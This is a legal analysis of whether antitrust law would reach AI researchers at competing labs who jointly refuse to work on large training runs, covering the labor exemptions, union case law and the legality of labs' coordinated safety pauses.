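In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a civil rights boycott led by the NAACP as a form of expression. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co* describes how Black residents of a Mississippi county boycotted white merchants to seek equal treatment from businesses and local government. The merchants had relied on state law, so the Court was not interpreting Section 1, but lawyers have used the decision ever since to defend boycotts against antitrust claims.

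Missouri tried to use the Sherman Act to stop a political boycott. The National Organization for Women (NOW) was asking groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women. Missouri's motels and restaurants lost business, and the state asked for an injunction. The Eighth Circuit ruled for NOW, holding that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to cover a boycott by people who did not compete with the businesses they hurt, expected no profit, and wanted to influence a legislature.

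The judges found some support in an 1889 Senate debate. Senator James George of Mississippi complained that the antitrust bill would catch Southern farmers who had agreed not to buy jute bagging from a trust that controlled the supply. John Sherman, the bill's sponsor, replied that it contained nothing "to prevent a refusal by anybody to buy anything". He said the bill was aimed at people who produced or sold goods and combined to raise prices.

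Like NOW's members, the researchers want something for the public rather than higher pay. But NOW's supporters refused to buy, while the researchers are refusing to sell their labor. The researchers may also compete with one another for jobs. NOW wanted Missouri to ratify an amendment, while the pledge at Labs A, B and C is meant to stop certain training runs regardless of what any legislature does. The Eighth Circuit relied heavily on NOW's political goal, so this last difference probably hurts the researchers' case most.

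In its brief in the lawyers' case, the FTC distinguished the lawyers from the Mississippi boycotters by economic interest. It stressed that the boycotters were consumers who did not stand to profit from reduced competition, whereas the lawyers were competitors seeking a benefit for themselves. The researchers fall between the two groups because they sell their labor, as the lawyers did, but their pledge would not raise its price.

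*Claiborne* may also help people who are only loosely involved in a campaign. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hold individuals liable merely because they regularly attended NAACP meetings or stood outside stores and wrote down the names of Black customers who ignored the boycott. By analogy, a researcher who went to a meeting about the pledge but promised nothing should be in a much better position than one who signed it.

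### Asking for a law and striking for one

Competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would destroy their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in *Noerr* (1961), after railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign to get laws passed against truckers. It applied the same principle to lobbying executive officials in *Pennington* (1965), and the principle is now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. The doctrine easily covers "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the government to act. It should also cover a letter asking Congress to ban training runs above a stated size, even though such a ban would restrict output far more effectively than any pledge.

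The antitrust immunity covers petitioning the government. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court warned that companies could not claim it for boycotts or output restrictions just because they hoped to "spur legislative action". The lawyers in Washington lobbied lawfully in early 1983 but broke the law in September by refusing to take cases, even though they did both to get the same bill passed. The Federal Trade Commission's order against them left them free to petition the government and to give officials information in a noncoercive way.

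Abu Baker's proposed strike also combines lobbying with a work stoppage. The doctrine would protect the strikers' lobbying, but it would not automatically protect the stoppage that gave them time to lobby.

If the researchers at Labs A, B and C refused large runs only until Congress required outside evaluations, they could cite NOW's boycott, which was also meant to last until a legislature acted. A plaintiff would cite the lawyers, who lost after a boycott with the same kind of end point. The researchers would have a serious argument that their case is different because, unlike the lawyers, they would not be paid under the bill they wanted. But the Eighth Circuit's decision in NOW's case binds federal courts only in seven Midwestern and Southern states, and most of the leading AI companies are in California. The Supreme Court's later ruling against the lawyers binds every court in the country.

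### Signatories whose shares might gain

Many AI researchers own stock in their employers, which makes it harder to say that they gain nothing from a pledge to refuse work. For example, two people at Lab A, which currently has the best model, might sign the same pledge when one owns no shares and the other owns several million dollars' worth.

The cap might make the second researcher richer. Lab A would keep its lead longer, save the cost of a huge training run, and go on selling its existing model without competition from a better one. Shareholders in Lab C, which is behind, might also gain, because the cap would give it time to catch up. But the shares could just as easily fall, since investors in AI companies are paying largely for growth.

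The researcher with no shares has a good argument that she resembles NOW's members. Her colleague is closer to the steel company in *Allied Tube*, which tried to keep a rival's plastic product out of an industry safety code. As the FTC's brief recounts, the Court contrasted that company with the Mississippi boycotters because the company was motivated at least partly by a desire to lessen competition and stood to benefit financially.

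Owning stock does not prove such a motive. A researcher who could lose her job and her unvested shares by refusing is probably not doing it for the money. A plaintiff would look for more specific evidence, such as a message about protecting Lab A's lead, and might use it to cast doubt on everyone's motives. The risk is greater if senior people with large holdings organize the pledge, and greater still if they chose a size limit that suits their own lab.

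Good motives also offer limited protection. They support an argument that the pledge is political or noncommercial and therefore outside the Sherman Act. If the court rejects that argument, the researcher with no shares faces the same law as her colleague. The engineers and the lawyers both lost even though they said they were serving the public.

### Penalties, and who could bring a case

An individual convicted under the Sherman Act faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, but criminal charges over a safety pledge seem very unlikely. According to the manual Felstead quotes, criminal cases involve fixing prices, rigging bids or dividing markets, and a pledge with no pay demand does none of these.

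A civil order from a court or the FTC is more plausible. In the FTC case, the agency ordered the lawyers' association and its leaders not to stop work together again, but did not make them pay a fine or damages. The order still prevented them from stopping work 16 years later. For researchers who think the next year or two will be decisive, an order like that would defeat the purpose of the pledge.

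Private suits could cost much more. A successful plaintiff recovers triple damages plus attorney's fees. Each participant is liable for the whole amount, and under federal antitrust law, one who pays cannot make the others contribute. A plaintiff would therefore want to sue the wealthiest signatories, even if they had played a minor part.

Someone who loses money because of an agreement can sue only if the injury is of the kind that antitrust law exists to prevent and the link between the agreement and the loss is reasonably direct. The lab that had to cancel a training run has the most direct loss, and *Apex* began as a suit by an employer. But the lab's complaint is that its staff would not work, which is not obviously an injury to competition. The complaint of a customer who had to wait for a better model seems closer to an antitrust injury, but the customer buys from the lab, not from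 the researchers, and would have difficulty proving its losses. A chip supplier that lost an order would be even further removed from the agreement.

State attorneys general avoid some of these difficulties because they can sue on behalf of their residents, as Missouri did against NOW. The trial judge let the state bring the case because the boycott was hurting its whole economy, but cautioned that this would not be true every time a state produced an expert on economic damage. Felstead points out that state attorneys general are not bound by federal decisions about whom to pursue. Even if a sympathetic federal administration declined to act, a state that wanted the models sooner could therefore still sue the researchers.

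### The ruling that would settle it

Under existing case law, a pledge by employees who ask for no money and favor no lab probably does not violate Section 1, mainly because of *Apex*. The 1925 coal decision is the main reason for doubt. No court has decided a case in which employees of competing companies refused work because they wanted less of the product to be made.

A court would have to decide whether employees who withhold only their own labor can restrain a market in which they sell nothing, when their stated aim is to restrict it. If the court decided they can, it would still have to choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason, and the employees would need the labor exemption.

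Whether antitrust law reaches employees who refuse work together is mostly a question of law, so a judge could answer it early, on a motion to dismiss, by assuming that everything in the complaint was true. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, could settle it for most of the leading labs, and the Supreme Court could settle it for the whole country. But judges often prefer to decide cases on narrower grounds. If the court found that the plaintiff had no right to sue, or that the researchers had never agreed on anything, those defendants would win, but the question would remain open for other employees.

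## Whether the labor exemption covers a refusal aimed at the product

If a court held that the researchers' pledge restrained trade, the researchers would need the statutory labor exemption. It is a very strong defense for ordinary strikers, because judges may not consider whether a strike is wise or how much it harms the public. But Congress intended the exemption for disputes about employment, and the researchers at Labs A, B and C mainly want to stop their employers from building a product.

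### How Congress took strikes out of antitrust law

Congress had to legislate the labor exemption twice because the courts undid much of its first attempt. The need for an exemption arose from *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908), the Danbury hatters' case, in which the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act covered the union's boycott. The hat manufacturer had attached individual members' homes to secure payment, so the case frightened ordinary workers as well as union leaders.

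Section 6 of the Clayton Act (1914) declares that human labor is not a commodity and that antitrust law does not forbid labor organizations or stop their members from lawfully pursuing legitimate aims. Section 20 lists things that people may do in a dispute over terms or conditions of employment, "whether singly or in concert", and provides that none of them violates any federal law. The list includes quitting, refusing to work, and peacefully persuading others to do the same. The researchers' pledge, their efforts to recruit colleagues, and even a mass resignation would all be covered if their disagreement with the labs counts as a dispute over employment.

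In *Duplex Printing Press Co. v. Deering* (1921), the Supreme Court limited section 20 to workers in a dispute with their own employer. The machinists' union wanted to organize a Michigan printing-press factory, and its members in New York tried to stop people there from hauling or installing the factory's presses. Section 20 did not protect the New York members because they did not work for the factory. On that reading, researchers at Labs B and C could not safely have joined a dispute between Lab A and its staff.

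The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 removed this limit. Under the Act, a labor dispute can exist between people who are not employer and employee, and working in the same industry or occupation is enough to take part in one. The researchers therefore do not lose the exemption just because they work for rival companies.

The text of the 1932 Act only restricts injunctions. The U.S. Supreme Court turned the Act into a defense against antitrust liability in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), a criminal case against four officials of the carpenters' union. The carpenters and the machinists both claimed the job of installing and dismantling machinery at the Anheuser-Busch brewery in St. Louis. The company gave the job to the machinists, so the carpenters went on strike, picketed, and asked people not to buy the beer.

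Justice Felix Frankfurter read the Sherman, Clayton and Norris-LaGuardia Acts together. Neither the government nor the brewery could have obtained an injunction against the strike, and he thought it would be "strange indeed" if the same peaceful conduct could send the strike's organizers to prison. He held that a union is exempt as long as it acts in its self-interest and does not combine with non-labor groups. A court may not then consider "the wisdom or unwisdom, the rightness or wrongness, the selfishness or unselfishness" of the union's goal.

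### The boycott of Soviet cargo

In January 1980 the president of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the East and Gulf coasts, ordered its members to stop handling cargo going to or from the Soviet Union. The union was protesting the invasion of Afghanistan. The dockworkers objected to what their work was helping to do, as the AI researchers would, and not to their own pay or conditions. Courts reached different results in two of the lawsuits that followed.

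In Boston, an importer of Russian plywood and hardwood sued under the Sherman Act, among other laws. The First Circuit held in *Allied International, Inc. v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1981) that the labor exemption did not apply. The court said a union acts in its self-interest if its activities bear "a reasonable relationship to a legitimate union interest". Protecting members' wages, hours or working conditions would qualify, but a political dispute with the Soviet Union did not.

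The dockworkers still won on antitrust. The judges thought the Sherman Act was not aimed at a limited refusal to handle goods by a union acting alone, and that such a refusal was a poor way to gain any commercial advantage. They added that a mere refusal to work by union members would break the Act only in "a rare case", unless the members had a specific anticompetitive purpose or had joined forces with non-labor groups. The importer had a better claim under secondary boycott law, which the U.S. Supreme Court later agreed has no exception for political boycotts.

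This ruling weakens the researchers' claim to an exemption but adds to the argument from *Apex* that they do not need one. Their pledge is also limited, since they would keep doing all their other work. But the dockworkers wanted to protest an invasion, while the researchers want to restrict a product, and a plaintiff would surely call that an anticompetitive object.

The other lawsuit came from Jacksonville, Florida, where dockworkers refused to load goods that President Carter's trade restrictions did not cover. Their employer sued to enforce a no-strike clause in its contract with the union. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, the employer's lawyer called the union's disapproval of trade with the Soviet Union "the decisive fact in this case".

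In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. Longshoremen* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a stoppage by dockworkers involved a labor dispute, and that the Norris-LaGuardia Act prevented a court from stopping it while an arbitrator considered the no-strike clause. The Act covers "any" labor dispute and makes no exception for those that begin as political protests. The stoppage qualified, whatever had inspired it, because the employment relationship was "the matrix of the controversy". The dockworkers and their employer were arguing over whether their contract let them stop work.

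The employer in *Jacksonville* wanted its contract enforced and made no claim under the Sherman Act. The Court therefore did not decide whether the dockworkers had acted in their self-interest in the sense that *Hutcheson* requires, or whether a customer could recover triple damages.

A lawyer for the researchers would still argue that *Jacksonville* undermines the First Circuit's ruling of the year before. *Hutcheson* treated the three statutes as one body of law, and Frankfurter thought it absurd to punish a strike that no court could stop. On that reasoning, a political refusal to load a ship, which *Jacksonville* treated as a labor dispute when the employer sought an injunction, should also count as one when an importer sues for damages.

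This is a good argument, but *Hutcheson* also made self-interest a separate condition, and lower courts still enforce it. The Second Circuit's *Drabinsky v. Actors' Equity Association* (2024) cited the First Circuit's account of the exemption with approval and did not suggest that *Jacksonville* had overruled it. For now, the researchers would have to show both that they have a labor dispute and that they are pursuing their own interest as workers.

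### Catastrophe, military use and conscience

Most of the leading labs are in California, so the Ninth Circuit's version of the test matters most. Under that test, a union's goals must be "among the traditional objectives of labor organizations", a formula the Second Circuit adopted in *Drabinsky*. The judges mentioned a union that dealt drugs or ran gambling as an obvious example of what would fall outside. AI safety is much closer to normal union business than that, but it is very different from wages.

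The researchers' unselfishness does not itself rule out the exemption, because under *Hutcheson* judges may not weigh it. Workers have also won with motives much less admirable than preventing a disaster. In *Hunt v. Crumboch* (1945), a union ruined a company by refusing to work with it out of personal antagonism. The U.S. Supreme Court found no antitrust violation, and compared the company to a manufacturer that fails because union members will not work for it. The company's business competitors would have broken the law by doing the same thing. It would be odd if workers could refuse to work because of a grudge but not because of a sincere fear for other people's lives. But the grudge in *Hunt* at least concerned the job, because the members would have had to work with the company.

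Researchers' fear of catastrophe has a weak connection to their jobs, because the catastrophe would harm them as members of the public. Some of the actors in *Drabinsky* complained about safety on the set. Staying away from a dangerous set makes an actor safer, but staying home during a large training run doesn't make a researcher any safer from a catastrophe.

The researchers would have a stronger case if they refused out of fear of losing their jobs. Courts readily accept that a union may try to preserve its members' work, and many researchers do expect AI to take over part of theirs. If they refused to build systems that automate AI research, they could describe this as refusing to build their own replacements, which is a traditional labor objective. But the concern would have to be sincere. A lawyer who brought up job losses after months of messages about human extinction would not be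 very convincing, especially if the researchers were threatening to resign.

Employees who refuse military work would most resemble the dockworkers. The First Circuit said that the labor laws do not give unions "a voice in the conduct of foreign policy". "We Will Not Be Divided", from Google and OpenAI staff, only asked the companies to turn down certain uses. Had the staff refused to do any work for the Pentagon until the companies agreed, a court that followed the First Circuit would probably have called the dispute political. An engineer who joined a lab to do medical research and is then told to work on targeting software has a stronger case, because her own job has changed.

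Objections of conscience are harder to classify. The ILA told the First Circuit that its only aim was to vindicate its members' consciences. The judges pointed out that the union could have defended the members who objected, but had instead ordered everyone to stop, including members who might not have objected. They left open what rights an individual might have to refuse work on grounds of conscience. The judges were discussing secondary boycotts and free expression, so their reasoning does not settle what counts as self-interest under antitrust law. It does suggest that researchers should ask for each person's right to decline the work rather than instruct everyone to decline it.

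### Who counts as labor

The researchers also lose the exemption if they combine with a non-labor group. The clearest case is a union that joins with businesses. The Clayton Act protects labor organizations formed for "mutual help", and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Allen Bradley* (1945) that this protection does not cover helping employers control markets and prices. But some individuals who join a pledge may not count as labor either.

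Salaried researchers easily qualify for the labor exemption because they sell their labor to the lab that employs them, but self-employed people may not. In *Columbia River Packers Association v. Hinton* (1942), fishermen who ran their own boats and sold their catch to canneries had formed a union. The U.S. Supreme Court held that their disagreement with a cannery was about the sale of fish and was not a labor dispute. In 1962, the Court took a similar view of self-employed "grease peddlers" in Los Angeles, who bought waste grease from restaurants and sold it to processors, and upheld an order that made their union expel them.

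Self-employed people can count as labor if their work is tied closely enough to that of employees. In *H. A. Artists & Associates v. Actors' Equity Association* (1981), theatrical agents challenged the actors' union's rules about which agents its members could use. The Supreme Court held that the agents were a labor group even though they were independent businesses, because they controlled access to acting jobs and their commissions came out of actors' pay. The Court also called theatrical producers "plainly" a non-labor group, although it allowed that an employer who competes with his employees for jobs might be an exception.

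In 2022, the First Circuit held that jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race because they wanted higher pay could rely on the Norris-LaGuardia Act, even though they were independent contractors. Abbott criticizes the ruling for blurring the boundary of the exemption. Unlike the fishermen, who had been selling fish, the jockeys were selling their own work. Abbott replies that wages and prices are hard to tell apart when a self-employed person sells her own time and skill.

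At least in the First Circuit, an independent researcher who sells her time to Lab A by the day is in much the same position as a jockey, but the founder of a small company that sells safety evaluations is not. Including him in the pledge at Labs A, B and C would be especially risky. The researchers are refusing to work until there is an outside evaluation, so a plaintiff could say that the strike was creating demand for his product.

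The researchers probably do not need a formal union. Section 20 protects "any person or persons", and the Supreme Court has applied the Norris-LaGuardia Act to a group that was not a union. In *New Negro Alliance v. Sanitary Grocery Co.* (1938), a civil rights organization picketed a Washington grocery store to make it hire Black clerks. The Court held that this was a labor dispute, although the organization did not represent the store's employees and its motive was racial equality. The ruling helps people who act for a cause, but the organization was asking for jobs, and a cap on training runs has no such obvious link to employment.

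Even so, forming a union would help. Section 6 expressly protects labor organizations, and most of the case law, including *Hutcheson*, is about unions. A judge would quickly accept that a recognized union with elected officers and a list of workplace demands is a labor group, but might question whether forty people in an encrypted chat are one.

Large equity holdings do not by themselves make a researcher count as a non-labor group. The producer in *Drabinsky* pointed out that some members of the actors' union were also producers who competed with him. The Second Circuit found that this did not matter because he had not alleged that those members had anything to do with the boycott, and because they also competed with other members for work as actors or stage managers. A researcher paid largely in shares is in a stronger position than those members were, because she may have no say in how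 her company is run.

If a cofounder who owns a tenth of Lab A and can decide what it builds helped to plan the pledge, a plaintiff could argue that the researchers had combined with an employer, whatever the cofounder's job title. Shares could also weaken the claim of self-interest if the messages showed that the organizers wanted to protect the value of their stock, because they would then have been acting as investors rather than as workers.

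### Who has to prove it

In *Drabinsky*, the judges also decided which side has to prove whether the exemption applies. Garth Drabinsky produced the Broadway musical *Paradise Square*, and cast members complained of unpaid wages, unsafe conditions and racial insensitivity. Their union, Actors' Equity, stopped work for a day and then put him on its "Do Not Work" list, which discouraged its own members and those of four related unions from working with him. He claimed this was an illegal boycott.

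The Second Circuit held that a plaintiff who sues a union must allege, and eventually prove, that the exemption does not apply. The Sixth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits had already held the same. In 2008 the First Circuit treated the exemption as something for the union to prove, but only, it seems, because the union had conceded the point. For strikes and boycotts, which Congress specifically protected, the plaintiff needs "a very strong showing" that the union was not acting in its self-interest. Drabinsky had no such evidence, and the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal of his case.

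The producer's law firm asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined, according to Bona Law's *Labor Antitrust*. The firm tells potential clients that the exemptions often do not cover what unions do, and offers to take the right case against a union on contingency, so the client pays only if it wins. This is advertising, so it is weak evidence of how far the exemptions reach. But a customer of the labs that wanted to sue might not have to pay up front.

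Putting the burden on the plaintiff would help researchers less than it helped the actors. Drabinsky's own complaint described a dispute about wages and safety at work, which largely established the union's defense. A complaint against the researchers would quote their pledge. If the pledge said its purpose was to prevent training runs above a certain size and never mentioned employment, that quotation alone would largely meet the plaintiff's burden. An informal group might also have to persuade the judge that this rule, which courts developed for unions, applies to it.

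In a more recent case, a court dismissed a claim against the grocery chains Kroger and Albertsons over what their executives had discussed during union negotiations. Cernak (2026) explains in *Key Development in the Nonstatutory Labor Exemption to the Antitrust Law* that the judge saw the alleged coordination as a matter of the labor market rather than competition in groceries. The case involved employers and the nonstatutory exemption, so it doesn't directly cover employees who act alone. But the same distinction would hurt researchers whose stated aim is to change what their employers sell.

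### Two demands at Labs A, B and C

Suppose the researchers ask each lab to add a clause to its employment contracts. The clause would let employees decline to work on a training run above the stated size, without losing pay or their jobs, until an outside evaluation was in place. The researchers refuse to do that work until the labs agree.

The exemption probably covers a demand for this clause. Like the right to refuse that Google DeepMind's London staff asked for, the clause would be a term of employment, and protection from dismissal is plainly in the researchers' interest as workers. They can make the demand at all three labs together because the Norris-LaGuardia Act covers people in the same industry. A refusal that delays a model is no different from a wage strike that shuts a factory. The labs also could not object that the clause is unnecessary or that a milder one would do, because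 courts do not ask whether a union chose the best way to serve its members.

The labs would argue that the clause was really a cap. Drabinsky similarly argued that the actors' complaints were a pretext, and lost because he had no facts to support it. The labs might find such facts in the researchers' messages. The best evidence would be what happened after Lab A signed. If its researchers accepted the clause and Lab A went ahead with the run using willing staff, the demand was about employment. If the researchers had all promised one another to use their new right until no lab could train a large model, a judge could reasonably conclude that their aim was to stop the training rather than to win the contract clause.

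Now suppose the same researchers refuse the same work but demand only that the companies stop it. They would still refuse if Lab A doubled their pay and promised never to fire them. This is hard to call a dispute over terms of employment, because no change in those terms would end it.

Under *Jacksonville*, their reasons for refusing Lab A's order to work on the run do not matter, because the refusal itself creates a disagreement with their employer about what the job requires. This might be enough to prevent a federal court from ordering them to end the refusal. But unlike the dockworkers, they have no union contract with a no-strike clause to argue about, and a claim for damages would still raise the question of self-interest. Under the First and Ninth Circuits' tests, they would more likely than not lose the exemption. They would then have to argue that their refusal does not restrain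 trade.

Two groups could refuse the same tasks and have quite different protection if only one asked for a contract clause. Many campaigns would ask for the clause and also make a demand about the product. That would probably be safer than making the product demand alone, since the exemption requires only a reasonable relationship to a legitimate labor interest, but it would depend on whether the researchers seemed to care about the clause.

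A right to refuse is the safer demand, but it is also less likely to stop the run, because Lab A can still use other people or AI systems, which do more of the work each year. An organizer whose main goal is to keep certain models from existing may therefore get the most protection from the exemption by demanding something else.

### What a court or Congress could settle

The Supreme Court could remove most of the doubt by deciding whether a refusal that counts as a labor dispute under *Jacksonville* automatically satisfies the self-interest condition in *Hutcheson*. If so, employees who act without business partners could jointly refuse almost any assigned work, whatever their reasons. If not, judges will have to decide which causes are traditional enough to qualify, and researchers will not know whether theirs does until someone sues them.

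The Ninth Circuit could clarify sooner whether a "traditional" objective can include public safety. But if a court agreed with the First Circuit that a mere refusal to work rarely violates the Sherman Act, it could dismiss the case without deciding whether the exemption applied.

Congress could amend the Norris-LaGuardia Act so that its definition of a labor dispute includes a refusal to do work that employees reasonably believe could cause a catastrophe. Without a new law, the researchers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. A favorable letter would make a case by the federal government much less likely, but it would not stop a state attorney general or a customer of the labs from suing.

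## What changes when executives or companies join the agreement

The researchers' two best defenses depend on who takes part. In *Apex* and *Hutcheson*, the unions acted without business partners. Lab A's chief executive would weaken both defenses by joining the pledge, even if he shared the researchers' fears. He could cancel a large training run, whereas a researcher who refuses to work on one leaves the lab free to find someone else.

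### A union that helped businesses control a market

In *Allen Bradley v. Local 3* (1945), a union lost its exemption while pursuing ordinary union goals. Local 3 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers wanted more jobs and better pay for its members in New York City. It persuaded or forced electrical contractors to buy equipment only from local factories that employed its members. Those factories agreed to sell in the city only to contractors that employed Local 3 members.

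These contracts grew into a system that covered the whole local industry. Committees of union officials, contractors and manufacturers kept out equipment made elsewhere and punished firms that broke the rules. Wages rose, but so did prices, and some factories sold the same goods for far less outside New York. Manufacturers from elsewhere, who had lost the New York market, sued the union.

The Supreme Court accepted that Local 3 was serving its members and assumed that a contract not to buy from nonunion factories might be lawful on its own. But the union had joined businesses that were suppressing competition among themselves and shutting out everyone else, and Congress had not exempted unions that help businesses do this. The Court acknowledged that the same union activity could be legal or illegal depending on whether the union acted alone.

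The researchers could end up in Local 3's position even if they don't intend to benefit the companies. If the chief executives of Labs A, B and C agreed on a cap, and the researchers promised to walk out of any lab that exceeded it, the researchers would be enforcing an agreement between competitors, much as Local 3 did with its boycotts.

### Which union contracts the courts protect

Collective bargaining requires unions to make agreements with employers, so *Allen Bradley* cannot make every union contract suspect. The nonstatutory labor exemption protects some of these agreements. Courts inferred it from the labor statutes, which encourage collective bargaining and would make little sense if antitrust law punished the resulting agreements.

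The Supreme Court limited unions' exemption from antitrust law in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large coal companies had conspired to drive small mines out of business. The union had allegedly agreed to demand the same high wages from every mine, including those that could not afford them, and to stop opposing the large companies' use of machines. The Court held that a union may decide on its own to seek the same wages everywhere, but loses the exemption if it promises one group of employers that it will impose those terms on their competitors.

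*Jewel Tea* concerned a contract that stopped Chicago food stores from selling fresh meat before 9 a.m. or after 6 p.m. A supermarket chain wanted to sell packaged meat at night and said it needed no butchers on duty to do so. The butchers' unions won by six votes to three, although the majority disagreed on the reasons. Justice Byron White concluded that the restriction was closely enough related to wages, hours and working conditions, because the trial judge had found that night sales would require butchers to work at night, add to their daytime work, or give their work to other people. White thought the unions would have had a much weaker case if night sales had not affected the butchers' jobs.

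In *Connell* (1975), a plumbers' union picketed a general contractor in Dallas until the company promised to give plumbing work only to firms with union contracts. The union did not represent the contractor's employees and did not want to. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the antitrust exemption did not apply, because the promise was not part of a bargaining relationship and shut out nonunion firms even if their efficiency let them charge less. The Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether the agreement violated antitrust law, so a union that loses the exemption can still win its case.

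The exemption can also protect employers who act together. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the National Football League's clubs had deadlocked with the players' union over pay for practice players, and jointly imposed a salary of $1,000 a week. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply because the clubs' action grew out of lawful bargaining, affected only the parties to it, and concerned a subject they were legally required to bargain over.

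The exemption does not protect agreements between employers about how they compete for customers. Cernak contrasts the recent ruling for Kroger and Albertsons with *California v. Safeway*, in which grocery chains had agreed to share profits during a strike. In 2011, the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the exemption because the arrangement was not closely enough tied to bargaining and could affect competition between the stores. The court also declined to hold the arrangement illegal without a fuller analysis.

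### A cap on training runs in a union contract

Suppose one union represents the researchers at Labs A, B and C and persuades each lab to accept the same clause, which bars it from beginning a training run above a stated size until an outside evaluation is in place. Unlike the plumbers' union in Dallas, this union would be bargaining on behalf of each lab's own employees.

The subject of the clause is a bigger problem, because a lab could obey or break it without changing anyone's pay, hours or duties. The researchers could argue, as the butchers did, that their working conditions are at stake, since large runs mean weeks of night shifts or the resulting models will take over their work. But a judge would then wonder why the clause did not simply limit night shifts or protect jobs. Employers generally do not have to bargain over the basic direction of the business, so the clause would also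 be hard to fit within the conditions in *Brown*. A court would probably see it as a restriction on the product.

A clause about staffing would have a better chance. The union could demand a minimum number of safety staff on duty before any large run begins, and limits on each person's hours. This might delay a run, just as the butchers' contract stopped evening sales, but it would directly regulate the researchers' work. It would not stop a lab willing to hire enough people.

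*Pennington* creates a separate difficulty, because no lab wants to accept a cap that its rivals can ignore. Lab A's negotiators would ask whether Labs B and C were going to sign. The union could answer that it intended to seek the same clause everywhere, but a promise to Lab A to impose the clause on the other two would be the kind of bargain that *Pennington* forbids. A clause that took effect only once all three labs had signed would be risky for the same reason.

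The three labs could instead bargain with the union as a group, as football clubs do. *Pennington* allows a union to make one agreement with several employers who bargain together. But competing AI companies would then be agreeing with each other on how much to build, which creates a serious risk under *Allen Bradley*. If only Lab A accepted the cap, there would be little reason for an antitrust case, because customers could still buy from Labs B and C.

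### Pauses that the labs agree among themselves

The labor exemption does not protect a pause that labs agree on without a union. Felstead treats such a pause as an agreement to limit output, which is usually per se illegal and, after *Professional Engineers*, hard to defend on safety grounds.

The most developed proposal for a pause is *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models. Other developers stop work on similar models when they learn of the result. Everyone resumes once researchers have studied the danger and the models meet set safety thresholds.

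Alaga and Schuett describe several ways for AI labs to coordinate, and Felstead finds that the antitrust risk rises with the level of commitment. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself, even if public pressure pushes them all toward the same decision.

A shared auditor makes the legal position less certain. Each lab signs its own contract with the auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or a rival's has failed a test. The labs make no direct promises to one another, but a failed test at one lab still stops work at the others. Felstead thinks independent, objective tests could help the labs argue for the rule of reason. A plaintiff would probably cite *Interstate Circuit* (1939), in which a movie theater operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors and named all eight on the letter. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer that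 the distributors had agreed with one another, partly because each knew the others had received the same proposal.

The risk is greatest if the labs sign a contract with each other. They would be directly promising to limit research, development and supply, and a court might rule the contract illegal without considering why they made it.

A pause works better when it is binding. No lab will stop for long unless it can check that its rivals have stopped too, and the labs will want some penalty for cheating. But, as Felstead points out, the rules on notification, verification and penalties would also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement and what its terms were. Leaving these rules out would make the arrangement harder to prove, but the labs would then have less reason to trust it.

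OpenAI's charter contains an unusual example of how a company's promise to stop competing can turn into an agreement with a rival. OpenAI undertakes to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that the other company would presumably have to accept its help. The two companies would then have an arrangement under which OpenAI left the market.

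### Safe harbors and a legal duty to pause

Congress could remove most of this risk, and Felstead thinks the cleanest way would be to require labs by statute to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold. Companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. A state could do something similar, but only if it clearly chose to replace competition with regulation and actively supervised what the companies did. The state lawmakers who called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in September had done neither.

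A more modest option is a safe harbor that would protect agreements meeting set conditions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time, and are open to outside review.

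Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would be easier to get than a new law. But like a business review letter, it would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. Singh, writing in *ProMarket* about the antitrust risks of an AI security consortium led by Anthropic, notes that the Justice Department quickly issued review letters to medical suppliers that wanted to work together during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those suppliers were trying to produce and distribute more, however, and a pause would reduce output.

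Antitrust specialists mostly seem to prefer guidance to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most panelists asked about agreements to slow AI opposed an exemption, and several wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One objected even to weighing safety against competition, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of shared testing, but it is much harder to defend for a joint promise to stop training.

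The agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors dated from 2000 and described "safety zones" for arrangements that were unlikely to do harm, such as those between companies with no more than 20% of a market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. They opened a joint inquiry into possible replacements on 23 February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, from the law firm Wiley. The FTC asked, among other things, whether "labor collaborations" would benefit from guidance. That phrase could cover cooperation between employers, workers or both.

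Comments were due by 24 April (DLA Piper, 2026), although some arrived later. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbors covering AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by mid-November.

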